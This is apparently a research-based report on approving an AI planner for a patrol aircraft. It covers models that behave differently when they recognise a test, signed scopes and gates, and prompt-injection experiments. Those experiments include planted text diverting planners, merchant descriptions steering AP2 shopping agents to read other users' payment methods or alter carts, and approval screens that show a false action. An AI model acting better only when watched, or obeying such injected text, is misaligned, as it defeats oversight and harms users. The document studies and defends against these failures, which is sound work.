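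A model might have this ability without using it, but there is evidence that recognizing a test affects behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that covert behavior became rarer but the models also became more aware of their situation. Suppressing the models' reasoning about being in a test increased covert behavior, and introducing such reasoning decreased it. So some of the improvement may have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

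A newer blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, took a shortcut that counted as cheating in 34% of runs of a trap task. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, lowered the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice describes it as tentative.

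Anthropic looks inside its models for signs that they recognize a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the investigators' readings suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because an approver needs to know both to correct a failure rate.

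Models can behave worse in a safety test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for an attack.

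Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompt to tell the agents that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's correct purpose raised their success rate, while naming a wrong one lowered it. The test situations only approximately matched real ones. Still, a planner that mistakes the harbor master's board for a trap might ignore it in the simulator but follow it on the river.

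Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal a gap between test and field, however many flights go into it. Their proof compares two imaginary models. One always reports the ferry in situations that look like a test and never in situations that look real. The other reports it half the time everywhere. If half the situations look like tests, both score 50%. In another of their examples, a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If it misbehaves 20 points more often in the field, its true rate there is 25%.

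The unit can still check whether the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. It can build some situations from recorded flights and others from scratch, and compare the failure rates. It can add a line about testing to some prompts, as peralice did. Kaplan had two other models rate how test-like each of his questions looked, and the ratings did not predict the results. None of these checks is conclusive. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic admits its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

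Most of this evidence concerns the largest commercial models. Kaplan cites work in which larger models are better at recognizing tests, so a small planner compressed to fit an aircraft is probably worse at it. The officers should expect the problem to grow each time they install a more capable model.

### What the test report should state

An officer who wasn't at the tests needs enough detail to judge them. Abbas and colleagues list what developers should report together, including task success, failures by severity and changes after updates. The report for the patrol aircraft could contain the following entries. The results shown here are invented.

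| Entry | Patrol aircraft |
|---|---|
| System tested | Hashes of the planner bundle and serving software; temperature 0.2, reasoning on, seed; full text of the mission file, vendor's instructions and tool descriptions; memory empty at takeoff |
| Limits, set before the first flight | Leaving the zone: 1 in 1,000. Missing a truck that crosses: 1 in 50 |
| Situations | 3,000, drawn from two years of weather and traffic records; no snow, no radio jamming |
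| Failures | Left the zone in 0 flights, upper bound 0.1%. Missed a truck in 45 flights (1.5%), upper bound 1.9% |
| Hard cases | 20 cases, 100 flights each. The harbor master's board diverted the planner in 6 flights, and the other cases were clean |
| Self-disagreement | Different choice on a second run in 6% of situations |
| Attempts to break it | Four people for ten days; they found that a larger board diverts it more often |
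| Signs of test recognition | Reasoning mentioned a simulation in 4% of flights; same failure rate in those flights as in the others |
| Testers | The unit's own test team, without the vendor; all logs kept |

The planner meets both limits on these numbers, but an officer could still reasonably refuse to sign because of the board. The entry on situations matters as much as the results, because the officer learns from it not to use the aircraft in snow. If anyone is allowed to switch reasoning off to save battery, the report needs a second set of results.

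The mission file can include the hash of the test report. The officers' signature then also covers the evidence that was available to them.

### Which changes should require new tests

The unit should decide this before the first update arrives, while nobody is waiting for an aircraft. A workable set of rules would be:

- New weights, a newly compressed copy, a different tokenizer or chat template, a new temperature or reasoning setting, and any rewording of the mission, the vendor's instructions or the tool descriptions need the full test. Small edits get no exemption.
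- A patch to the serving software, or a new chip, may need less. If the system gives repeatable answers, the unit can replay the 3,000 saved flights and compare the outputs. If all of them match exactly, the old results very probably still hold. If any differ, the full test is due.
- Another river, another season or a new enemy tactic leaves the planner as it was but makes the old situations a poor sample. The unit has to draw new ones.
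- A new expiry time or mission number needs no test, provided the loading program removes it before the planner reads the file.

Memory complicates testing because it changes on every flight. The unit can empty it before each takeoff, which keeps the test valid but loses whatever the planner learned about the river. Or it can let the notes build up and retest with the current ones every few weeks.

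Results from the field should also trigger a retest. If the planner misses a truck in three of its first 20 real patrols, the officers can compare that with the report's upper bound of 1.9%. At that miss rate, three or more misses in 20 patrols would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Either the system has changed or the simulator is a poor copy of the river, and the unit should stop relying on the approval until it knows which.

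## Signing limits that separate software enforces

Any change to the model or its instructions voids the officers' test results. The officers can avoid part of this problem if, instead of an instruction that the planner has to interpret, they sign a scope, which is a machine-readable list of the actions, places, objects and times they permit. A gate, an ordinary program outside the planner, then compares each action the planner proposes with this list.

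The planner still reads the mission in words and decides where to look and what to write in its reports. But it has no direct connection to the autopilot. It can only propose actions, and the autopilot carries out the ones the gate allows.

### The patrol mission as fields

As a signed scope, the officers' mission for zone 4 could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | Serial number 0417 |
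| Mission number | 58, valid for one flight |
| Actions | Fly to a point, take pictures, send a report, return to base |
| Zone | Four corner points, plus a corridor to the base |
| Height | 120 to 400 meters |
| Times | Watch the river from 14:00 to 17:00 on Monday, then only return and report |
| Battery condition | At 20% or below, only return and report |
| Expiry | 18:00 on Monday |

The corridor is needed because the base lies outside zone 4. A person would understand that "Stay inside the zone" allows the flight home, but a gate enforcing those words without the corridor would block it, and the aircraft would circle until its battery ran out. The battery line also specifies that "Return at 20% battery" refers to the gauge reading in flight.

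The table has no row for "Report vehicles that cross" because a gate can block a forbidden action but can't make the planner carry out a required one. If the planner flies for three hours without mentioning the ferry, it stays within the limits in every field. Ordinary software can take over some duties. For example, the autopilot can start the flight home at 20% without waiting for the planner. But software can't take over the reporting unless it can recognize a crossing vehicle, which is what the unit installed the planner to do.

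The actions that the gate will accept depend on the mission M, the state s and the time t. (Here s means the state of the aircraft, such as its position and battery charge, and not the serving software.) The permitted set is

> Π_M(s, t) = all actions a that pass every check in mission M, given state s and time t

An action that fails a single check is outside the set. For mission 58, the set changes during the afternoon:

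- At 14:20 with 55% battery, it contains flights to any point in the zone or corridor between 120 and 400 meters, pictures, reports and the return to base.
- At 15:40 with 19% battery, it contains only the return and reports.
- At 18:10 it is empty, whatever the battery charge.

An empty set is fine for a delivery robot, which can stop where it is, but an aircraft delayed by a headwind still has to land. The officers therefore need a small emergency set, with its own narrow conditions, that stays valid after the mission ends.

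The officers can't predict the planner's decisions, but they can read eight lines and work out what is permitted at any time and battery charge. Two officers who do this separately should get the same answer.

### How the gate checks one action

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) develops this design for robots that use a language model as a planner. In one example, a hospital robot has a signed order to take medicine to station 101. On the way, it sees a notice that station 101 is closed and that deliveries should go to station 103. The robot can drive to 103 without hitting anyone, so a physical safety check would allow the trip, but nobody with the authority to change the destination has done so.

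On the patrol, suppose the planner wants to read the number plates on the ferry at 14:20 and writes "Descend to 60 meters over the landing stage". A small program first translates this into a standard form with an action type, a destination and a height. If a value is missing or ambiguous, the program rejects the action instead of guessing. The gate then makes these checks in order:

1. The certificate of whoever signed the mission is valid, and so is the signature.
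2. The mission has the right format and has not expired.
3. Nobody has revoked mission 58, and the aircraft has not already completed it.
4. The mission names this aircraft.
5. The action is in the permitted set. The landing stage is in the zone, and the time and battery are fine, but 60 meters is below the minimum of 120. The gate rejects the action and returns the reason.

If the planner then proposes 120 meters, the action passes. The gate next checks whether this kind of action needs extra approval from a supervisor, records its decision and forwards the command. It can verify the signature once at the start of the mission and repeat only the quick comparisons for each action.

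The autopilot acts on a command only if it passes both this gate and a separate one that checks physical safety. For example, flying at 120 meters inside the zone is within the officers' limits, but a power line may be in the way.

Chepuri and Srivastava also label every value with its source, such as operator, trusted sensor, camera or model output. Only an operator or supervisor may set protected fields like the destination. This is sensible for the hospital robot, where there is a signed destination to compare against. It would be harder to apply to the patrol, where the planner chooses its own points within the zone. The planner reads the mission, its notes and the harbor master's board, and the coordinates it produces don't show which of these it followed.

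A gate can also correct an action instead of rejecting it. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone with a language-model planner and a separate layer that checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. If a command specifies a height outside the permitted band, the layer changes it to the nearest permitted height. If a command specifies a point outside the permitted area, the layer cancels it and reports the failure so that the drone can replan. Correction keeps the flight going, but the aircraft then takes an action that neither the planner nor an officer chose.

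### What the proof guarantees

Chepuri and Srivastava prove a theorem they call authorization soundness. It assumes an attacker who controls the planner completely and can see as many validly signed missions as they like. Even so, the attacker can get the gate to accept an action outside the permitted set of a signed mission only by doing one of two things:

> chance of a bypass ≤ chance of forging a signature + chance of finding two missions with the same hash

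Both chances are practically zero for standard signatures and hashes. To see why the bound holds, suppose the gate accepted a forbidden action. If the operator never signed the mission, the attacker either forged a signature or reused one from another mission with the same hash. If the operator did sign the mission, the action can't have been forbidden, because the gate checked that it was in the permitted set.

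That last step assumes that the gate correctly decides whether an action is in the set. This assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, so the theorem mainly guarantees that an attacker can't swap the mission for another. The proof also assumes that nobody has stolen the operator's key and that the attacker can't tamper with the gate, the clock, the record of used missions or the software that estimates the robot's state.

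These assumptions are still much easier to check than a claim about a language model. The prototype's core is about 1,800 lines of Python, which a reviewer can read in a few days.

### 240 attempts to divert the planner

Chepuri and Srivastava then tested whether planners depart from a signed mission and whether the gate stops them. In each trial, a planner received a mission together with planted text, such as a printed note or an audio transcript, meant to change it. They tested six kinds of change, including a different destination, a different object and a larger area, with ten trials of each. The planted text came from fixed templates in one version, while in the other a second model rewrote it after seeing how the planner had responded.

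| Planner | Planted text | Planner left the signed mission | Gate rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 (18.3%) | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 (83.3%) | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 (60.0%) | 36 of 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. The two planners differed greatly and did not always share the same weaknesses. With the fixed text, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a substitute object in all ten trials but never changed the destination, while Qwen2.5 7B accepted the substitute and changed the destination every time.

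Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary. They tested only two small models and used no physical robot or simulator, so the "actions" were structured descriptions that the gate accepted or rejected. The 109 rejections are also weaker evidence than they look, because the trials mostly repeated a few kinds of violation, and a program that rejects one wrong destination will reject the next one too.

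There is even less evidence that the gate lets useful work through. In a separate test with hand-written actions, it accepted all seven legitimate ones and rejected all eleven forbidden ones. The safety check alone had accepted all eleven. By the formula for clean flights, seven successes are compatible with a gate that wrongly rejects up to 35% of legitimate actions.

The strongest practical argument for a gate is that its limits don't depend on the planner. If a vendor replaces the model every month, the unit has to retest how well each new planner does the job, but not whether the aircraft stays in zone 4. That part of the approval remains valid as long as the new planner's output goes through the same translation.

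The officers can therefore review a scope by asking what the worst possible planner could do within it. Under the scope in the table above, it could spend three hours photographing the friendly engineers and send the pictures to anyone, because no field limits who may receive reports. Adding a field that allows only the headquarters address would fix that. A mission written in plain words is hard to review this way, because the worst planner could interpret the words in any way.

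### When the fields, the sensors or the translation are wrong

A gate enforces exactly what the officers signed. In an early run by Chepuri and Srivastava, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into the mission. The planner proposed returning when the battery was not low, and the gate accepted the action. After they added the condition and replayed the same action, the gate rejected it. The perfect score is presumably for the mission after this fix.

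The patrol scope has the same gap, because it permits a return at any time. A painted board telling all aircraft to go home could end the patrol without breaking any limit. The officers could allow a return only at low battery, at 17:00 or on an operator's order, but the gate would then keep an aircraft with a failing engine on patrol. They have to decide which error to accept, a choice that a mission written in plain words would have left to the planner.

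The gate also depends on what the sensors report. Chepuri and Srivastava give the example of a robot whose positioning system places it in room 101 when it is in room 103. The gate would approve an action that is right for 101, and the robot would carry it out in 103. An enemy could also transmit false satellite navigation signals that place the patrol aircraft over zone 4 while it drifts across a border. Every check would pass unless the aircraft also compared the camera picture with a map.

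The translation is another weak point. Suppose the planner outputs "height 120" in meters and the gate checks it in meters, but the autopilot interprets it in feet. The gate accepts the command, and the aircraft descends to about 37 meters. Chepuri and Srivastava's proof assumes that the translated action describes what the machine will physically do, so it does not cover errors like this. The unit should test that assumption separately by sending known commands through the gate and measuring what the aircraft does.

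### Letting a model write the fields

Writing eight fields by hand takes a few minutes, so a headquarters that sends out forty missions a day may prefer to have a language model turn each written order into fields for an officer to sign. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works, using office decisions instead of flights.

The experiment used 48 artificial tasks about computer access, payments and suppliers. In each, one agent read a request and passed it on to two others, which proposed settings, and a fourth made the final decision. All four ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the signed version, the first agent copied each requirement word for word from the request and added a condition that a program could check, such as "the sum of A and B is at most 5". Ordinary code discarded any quote that wasn't in the request, signed the list, and later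 checked the final decision against every condition. If the decision failed, the agent got one chance to repair it, and if it failed again the system took no action. In the comparison version, the agents passed on the requirements as structured text, with no signature or check.

The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke one of the original requirements:

| Situation | Structured text, no check | Signed list, checked by code |
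|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% |
| Someone changes a requirement on the way | 91.7% | 0% |
| False information reaches one of the proposing agents | 64.6% | 14.6% |
| False information reaches the deciding agent | 52.1% | 12.5% |
| Someone changes the request before signing | 79.2% | 37.5% |

Averaged over the three attacks in the middle rows, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signature was essential when someone changed a requirement in transit. With the same list and checks but no signature, 79.2% of decisions were unsafe, because the code enforced the forged requirement. So a unit that installs a gate but doesn't protect the list of limits gains very little against this attack.

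Most of the improvement came from refusing to act. Without an attack, both versions reached a correct decision 43.8% of the time. When someone changed a requirement in transit, the signed version stopped almost every time and never reached a correct decision. Stopping is probably right for a payment, which can wait an hour, but it is another reason for an aircraft in flight to have an emergency set.

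The last row matters most to the officers. Adding one line to the request before the first agent read it raised unsafe decisions in the signed version from 14.6% to 37.5%. In the other two models the team tested fully, they rose from 11.1% to 63.9% and from 16.7% to 97.2%. All of these unsafe decisions came from a list that was already wrong when the system signed it. An order from headquarters could lead to the same failure if it passed through a shared inbox or had a forwarded message attached.

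Even without an attacker, the model made mistakes when it wrote the list. Of 139 requirements that Qwen3-8B extracted, 54 were only preferences in the original request. Such a model could turn the line "Start on the north bank if convenient" in an order into a rule, and the gate would then ground the aircraft on a day when the south bank was more convenient. With the other two models, the signed version did slightly worse than plain structured text when there was no attack (11.1% unsafe against 2.8%, and 16.7% against 8.3%), largely because the code enforced requirements that the models had extracted incorrectly. The team did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

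To measure how much of the remaining risk came from this step, the researchers gave the system a perfect list for the same tasks. Qwen3-8B then made no unsafe decisions in 240 runs, and its rate of correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

They also compared the code with a language model doing the checking. Given the same information, the code caught 78.7% of the 61 cases where the deciding agent's first answer broke a requirement, and the model caught 59.0%. The model also raised many more false alarms. This is good evidence for putting ordinary software in the gate, although a stronger model or a better prompt might narrow the difference.

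Checks before signing can help. The researchers wrote a program that looks for words such as "must" and "only" in the request and refuses to sign if the list doesn't cover the sentences that contain them. In a replay of the recorded runs, it stopped every unsafe decision that the added line caused. It also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of ordinary requests, depending on the model, though some of those would have led to unsafe decisions anyway. The researchers acknowledge that this is a best case, because they took some of the program's word lists from the attacks it had to stop.

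These tasks were small and artificial, and the team did not test the largest commercial models. Twelve tasks with GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, showed the same pattern. The share of unsafe decisions rose from 8.3% without an attack to 75.0% with the added line. A larger model would probably extract requirements more accurately, but it would still read the added line as part of the order.

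This suggests that the patrol officers should compare the fields with the original order, not with a summary that the same model wrote. They need to receive that order through a channel that proves where it came from. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend having a person confirm the list when the stakes are high, but they didn't test how many errors a person would catch.

### Attaching a proof to an action

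So far, anyone who relies on the limits has to trust the gate. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent should attach to an action a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal condition. The receiver can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its work.

The first step is to turn the condition into arithmetic. A true statement gets the value 0 and a false one a positive value. "A equals B" becomes (A − B)². To join two statements with "and", you add their values, and to join them with "or", you multiply them. Suppose the condition is that the mission number m is 58 and the aircraft is in map square 4 or 5, with g for the map square:

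> (m − 58)² + (g − 4)² × (g − 5)²

In square 5 the result is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the condition holds. In square 7 it is 0 + 9 × 4 = 36, so it doesn't. A cryptographic proof system can produce a short proof that the result is zero. With a zero-knowledge system, the proof doesn't reveal the values that went into the formula.

Gabbay's certificate contains the proof, the proposed action, the public data needed to check it, and identifiers for the policy, the program that translated the policy into arithmetic, and the proof system's settings. The receiver rejects the action if the proof fails. Gabbay says a valid proof doesn't show that someone chose the right policy or that the translating program is free of bugs. The missing battery condition would therefore have gone undetected here too, despite a valid proof. He doesn't report how long a proof takes to make, and lists measuring this as future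 work.

The aircraft's own gate doesn't need a proof, because it can compare 60 with 120 directly. A proof is more useful to an outside party. Suppose a neighboring country lets the patrol use its airspace at or above 120 meters but shouldn't learn the aircraft's exact route. A zero-knowledge proof could show that every height was at least 120 meters without revealing any positions. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a working gateway for such proofs between software agents. Its proofs start from a value that the agent has committed to, so if the altimeter reads 30 meters too high, the aircraft can commit to the wrong height and still produce a valid proof about it.

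An action can pass the gate's check and still break a limit while it runs. Suppose the planner asks to fly to the far corner of the zone when the battery is at 22%. The gate accepts because 22% is above the 20% limit, but the flight uses 7% and the aircraft arrives with 15%. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) deals with this by requiring each tool call to carry a proof that the agreed limits will hold throughout its execution, even if permitted changes happen before it starts. The proof covers only the effects included in the model of the tool. For the aircraft, that model would have to include how much extra battery the aircraft uses in a headwind. It may be easier to cap each flight at one kilometer so that the gate checks the battery more often.

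### Proving that the check ran

A foreign inspector might accept the scope but still doubt that the aircraft used the gate. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar doubt about AI agents, whose developers can advertise a safety check and then skip it. The method puts the agent inside a wrapper program that contains the check, and runs both in an isolated part of a processor. As in the hardware attestation of a model, the processor signs a statement, but this one ties each answer to the wrapper's hash. Users can compute the expected hash from the wrapper's published source code, while the agent stays secret.

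The team changed a line of the check in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification correctly failed every time. Running inside the isolated area made responses and checks 34% slower on average. The signed statement added a tenth of a second, and a user could verify it in about 5 milliseconds. The rented computer cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent.

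The proof shows that the check ran, but the check can be wrong. One check used Llama Guard 3, a language model that looks for harmful content. It caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and only 59% of its warnings were correct. Because the check has to be public, a dishonest developer can also test against it until something gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

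The idea fits a gate with fixed rules better than a check by another model. An inspector who knows that the gate ran and can read its rules knows what it did with each input. The inspector still has to trust the inputs and the hardware, which the air force owns.

The inspector would also need to know that no command bypassed the gate. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) separates evidence that someone authorized an action from evidence of what a machine then did. A signed record that the gate accepted "return to base" doesn't show that the aircraft returned. For evidence of what the machine did, *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a system that issues a certificate only if the record of an action passes a set of checks. The hardest assumption is that the record is complete. According to the paper's analysis, it is complete if only the component that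 carries out actions has the credentials to do so. On the aircraft, the autopilot should accept commands only from the gate, using a key that the planner can't read. It should also never fall back to taking orders from the planner when the gate crashes, a shortcut that Chepuri and Srivastava warn against.

### Words that don't fit in a field

The conditions in *Signed but Not Safe* are comparisons between whole numbers, joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". A gate can handle more than this, such as whether a point lies inside a zone, but every limit must be expressible as a test on values that the aircraft can measure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues note that real companies' requirements often can't be written this way, and they didn't measure what happens to those that can't.

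The most awkward word in the unarmed patrol's orders is "unusual", but "Report anything unusual" can stay a plain instruction because an unnecessary report takes an officer only a minute. Suppose the command later wants an armed aircraft over the same river, with the order "Engage hostile vehicles if the attack is proportionate". The zone, times and expiry still work well as fields, but "hostile" and "proportionate" do not.

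The officers could try to define a hostile vehicle as a military truck that crosses from the north bank and doesn't answer a radio call. That would include soldiers without a radio who are coming to surrender, and villagers fleeing in an abandoned army truck. It would leave out a civilian car whose driver is directing artillery fire. Adding conditions would fix some of these errors and create others, because whether a vehicle is hostile depends largely on what the people in it intend, which the aircraft's sensors can't detect.

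"Proportionate" is even harder to write as a limit. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. These two quantities have no common unit. The advantage also changes with events, which a number the officers signed days earlier can't take into account. For example, a truck full of ammunition matters more on the morning of an offensive than during a ceasefire negotiation.

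They can still sign a limit that is stricter than the word, for example "No attack if anyone who may be a civilian is within 200 meters". This is worth doing if the aircraft can detect people reliably. The limit blocks many of the clearest violations, along with some lawful attacks. But an attack that respects it may still be disproportionate, for example if it destroys the only bridge to a hospital.

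Another way is to let a model fill in the field. The scope would require a hostility score of at least 0.9, a classifier would produce a score from the camera picture, and the gate would check that score against the limit. The signature would be valid and the comparison exact, but the judgment would depend on the classifier, which can be wrong about an unfamiliar situation just as the planner can. The log would also show "0.93", which looks like a measurement although it is the classifier's judgment. If the officers don't want a model to make that judgment, a person has to make it while looking at the vehicle on the screen.

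## Signing each action as it is proposed

An officer who judges the vehicle on the screen can also sign that judgment. In the narrowest form of approval, the officers sign one exact action just before the aircraft carries it out. They don't have to predict how the planner will interpret "Report vehicles that cross", because they see the next action it proposes.

### One descent from proposal to execution

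Suppose the scope of mission 58 requires fresh approval for flight below 200 meters. At 14:20 the planner proposes a closer look at the ferry.

1. The planner proposes a descent over the landing stage. A small program translates this into fields: aircraft 0417, mission 58, fly to the landing stage, height 120 meters. It adds a one-time number and a deadline of 14:22.
2. The aircraft sends the fields and its latest picture to the ground station, and the officers' devices display them.
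3. Two of the three officers agree, and their devices produce a threshold signature over the fields.
4. The gate on the aircraft checks the signature, the deadline and the one-time number. It compares the signed fields with the command on its way to the autopilot and blocks the command if they differ.
5. The autopilot descends, and the gate records the one-time number as used.

The officers now sign the action a itself in the formula a ~ P(action | w, s, p, x). New weights or an old note in memory can still change what the planner proposes, but the officers see the proposal before it takes effect.

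The display is the easiest step to get wrong. Many coding agents ask a person before they run a risky command, and the agent writes the description the person reads. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which an attacker who controls the agent shows a harmless description while a different command runs. To prevent this, Weng wants trusted software to build the display from the real action, on a screen the agent cannot draw on or respond to. The approval should be valid only for that action. The planner's comment, such as "Brief look, no risk", can appear on the officers' screens if the software labels it as the planner's text.

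Weng's prototype covers only part of this design, but it shows how hard the translation can be. It gave no warning for 10.0% of the entries on a public list of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect, and each of those would need a prompt. A longer list of trusted programs reduces the prompts but lets more attacks through. The problem is easier for the patrol aircraft, since its flight commands consist of a few numbers. Even a perfect display guarantees only that the officers see the real action, and Weng leaves open whether they understand it.

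### How agents pay for things

Signed actions are furthest along in shopping. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, lets an AI agent buy things for a person and records that person's approval in signed mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent is allowed to buy the items in a particular cart, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent is allowed to pay for them.

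If the user is present, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs the list of items and prices. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the user the purchase. After the user agrees, for example with a fingerprint, the software behind that screen signs both mandates. Each contains the hash of the merchant's signed cart, so neither is valid for a different purchase. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates with ordinary code and return signed receipts.

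AP2's *Flow Examples* also allows the company that supplies the agent to sign with its own key once the user has agreed. A valid signature then means the company vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence than the user's own signature.

The user can also approve a purpose and leave. For this the user signs open mandates, which AP2 defines as mandates not yet bound to a particular action. They contain limits and the agent's public key. When the agent later finds something suitable, it signs the final, closed mandates itself, and the companies check them against the user's limits. Take a user who wants a camera for at most $50:

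| | Approving the finished purchase | Approving the purpose in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | This camera, from this shop, for $49 | "One camera, at most $50" |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user, or the agent's supplier after the user agrees | The agent |
| What the companies check | That the cart is the one in the mandate | That the cart is within the limits |
| What can still vary | Nothing in the cart | The model, the shop and the price |
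| Whether the user must be there | Yes | No |

An open mandate is therefore much like the officers' signed scope, and a closed mandate signed by the user is like the signature on the descent. If a merchant or payment company can't determine whether a limit allows the purchase, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished cart.

### Valid signatures on purchases nobody wanted

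By design, AP2 enforces correct cryptography but doesn't guarantee that the information behind a mandate is trustworthy. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) pointed out this gap in an earlier version, and researchers have since measured how much it matters.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran Google's own sample code for AP2 with a dishonest merchant, who could write anything in the product descriptions. They tried three attacks on the small Gemini models associated with the sample agents:

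- A line in the description told the agent to look up another user's payment methods as well. The agent did so in 90% of 50 trials.
- A line told the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 56% of 50 trials, and the signatures on the altered carts were valid.
- A sentence claimed that the cheaper product was no longer available and that a more expensive one had replaced it. The agent recommended the expensive one in 73.3% of 90 trials.

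Louck and colleagues blocked the first two attacks without false alarms, using ordinary software that stops the agent from naming another user and compares the cart with the products and prices on display. The same checks rejected none of 68 carts that resulted from the false claim about availability. Each of those carts contained a real product at its real price, so the signed records alone showed no sign of the attack.

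Louck and colleagues improved the wording of the two instruction attacks over three rounds, raising the first one's success rate from 32% to 60% to 90%, so these rates describe a persistent attacker, not an ordinary shop. The false claim's success rate varied widely by model, from 41.1% on GPT-5.5 to 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. They scored what the agent recommended, not whether a person looking at the finished cart would have refused it. But that person would see a sensible product at a correct price, and would have to know that the cheaper one was still in stock to find a reason to refuse.

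Louck and colleagues propose checking with the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that fits the request, unless the user has stated a budget. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts. It also flagged all 16 honest requests for a premium product without a budget, and none of the 8 with one. They say a budget removes the extra questions without weakening the protection, which seems doubtful. If the user allows up to $100, a false claim could still move the agent from a $60 camera to a $95 one without a question.

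Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, attacked the limits that the user signs. They listed 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high risk, and demonstrated attacks for all eight. In one, the user asks for a camera for at most $50. A second model is supposed to warn the user if the open mandate exceeds the request, but someone has changed its instructions so that it accepts exceptions the context seems to justify. The merchant then claims in its catalog that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming the payee. The agent turns this into a limit of $80 with no restriction on the payee. The user sees the explanation, gets no warning, and signs. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, which is within the signed limits.

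Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid mandate signatures alone don't ensure a transaction reflects the user's intent if somebody has manipulated the information behind it. No complete public AP2 system existed at the time, so they tested one they had built, and real deployments may fail differently. They propose that the trusted screen show the exact maximum, state when a restriction is missing, and reject anything beyond the user's limit that the user hasn't explicitly authorized. The same fix would suit the patrol.

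On the river, the harbor master's board can mislead the planner as the false stock claim does. If the planner obeys the board and proposes a flight to the south landing at 150 meters, the officers see the true destination and height and get exactly the flight they sign, but the aircraft watches the wrong landing stage. Showing them the planner's reason for the flight would help, though the planner writes that explanation itself. Showing how the proposal differs from a fixed search pattern might be more reliable, much as Louck and colleagues compare each product with the cheapest alternative.

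### Recording who approved what

A log of valid signatures may not show whether a person approved each action individually or only signed limits in advance that covered it. The *Agent Authenticator* design (Ganesan, 2026) would record the difference with two separate flags. The flag mb means that the agent was acting within its mandate, and ha means that a human approved the specific action.

The design adapts passkeys, the keys in a phone or laptop that replace passwords. A person signs a mandate that lists the services an agent may use, the permitted actions, and the actions that need fresh approval, and sets an expiry time. A program separate from the agent holds the agent's keys and signs only actions that the mandate permits. If an action needs fresh approval, the program sends a summary to the person's device. The approval covers the hash of that one action, including a counter that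 always rises.

On the patrol, a flight along the north bank at 300 meters would have mb set but not ha. The descent to 120 meters would have both set and carry the officers' signature. If the planner tried to send a picture to an unlisted address, the program would refuse and record the refusal. An approved action must also be within the mandate, so an officer can't accidentally permit something the mandate excludes.

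The flags would make an approval much easier to judge afterwards, but the mb flag is only as good as the mandate, and it would be set in the $80 example. The ha flag, like any signature, doesn't show how carefully the officer looked. Ganesan has not built a full version or measured anything, and says user studies are needed to find out whether people review such requests carefully.

### Effects that the command doesn't name

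Officers who read an exact command may still not know what it will do. For example, "python3 helper.py" runs a file, and its effects depend on what the file contains. Weng's software therefore opens such files before it asks for approval.

Purchases have the same gap. If an agent rents a server, AP2 can show that the user authorized the payment. But according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), a successful AP2 check is logically independent of the later decisions about which resource the seller delivered and whether to activate it. For its experiments, the paper adds a signed record, outside AP2, of what the server can actually do.

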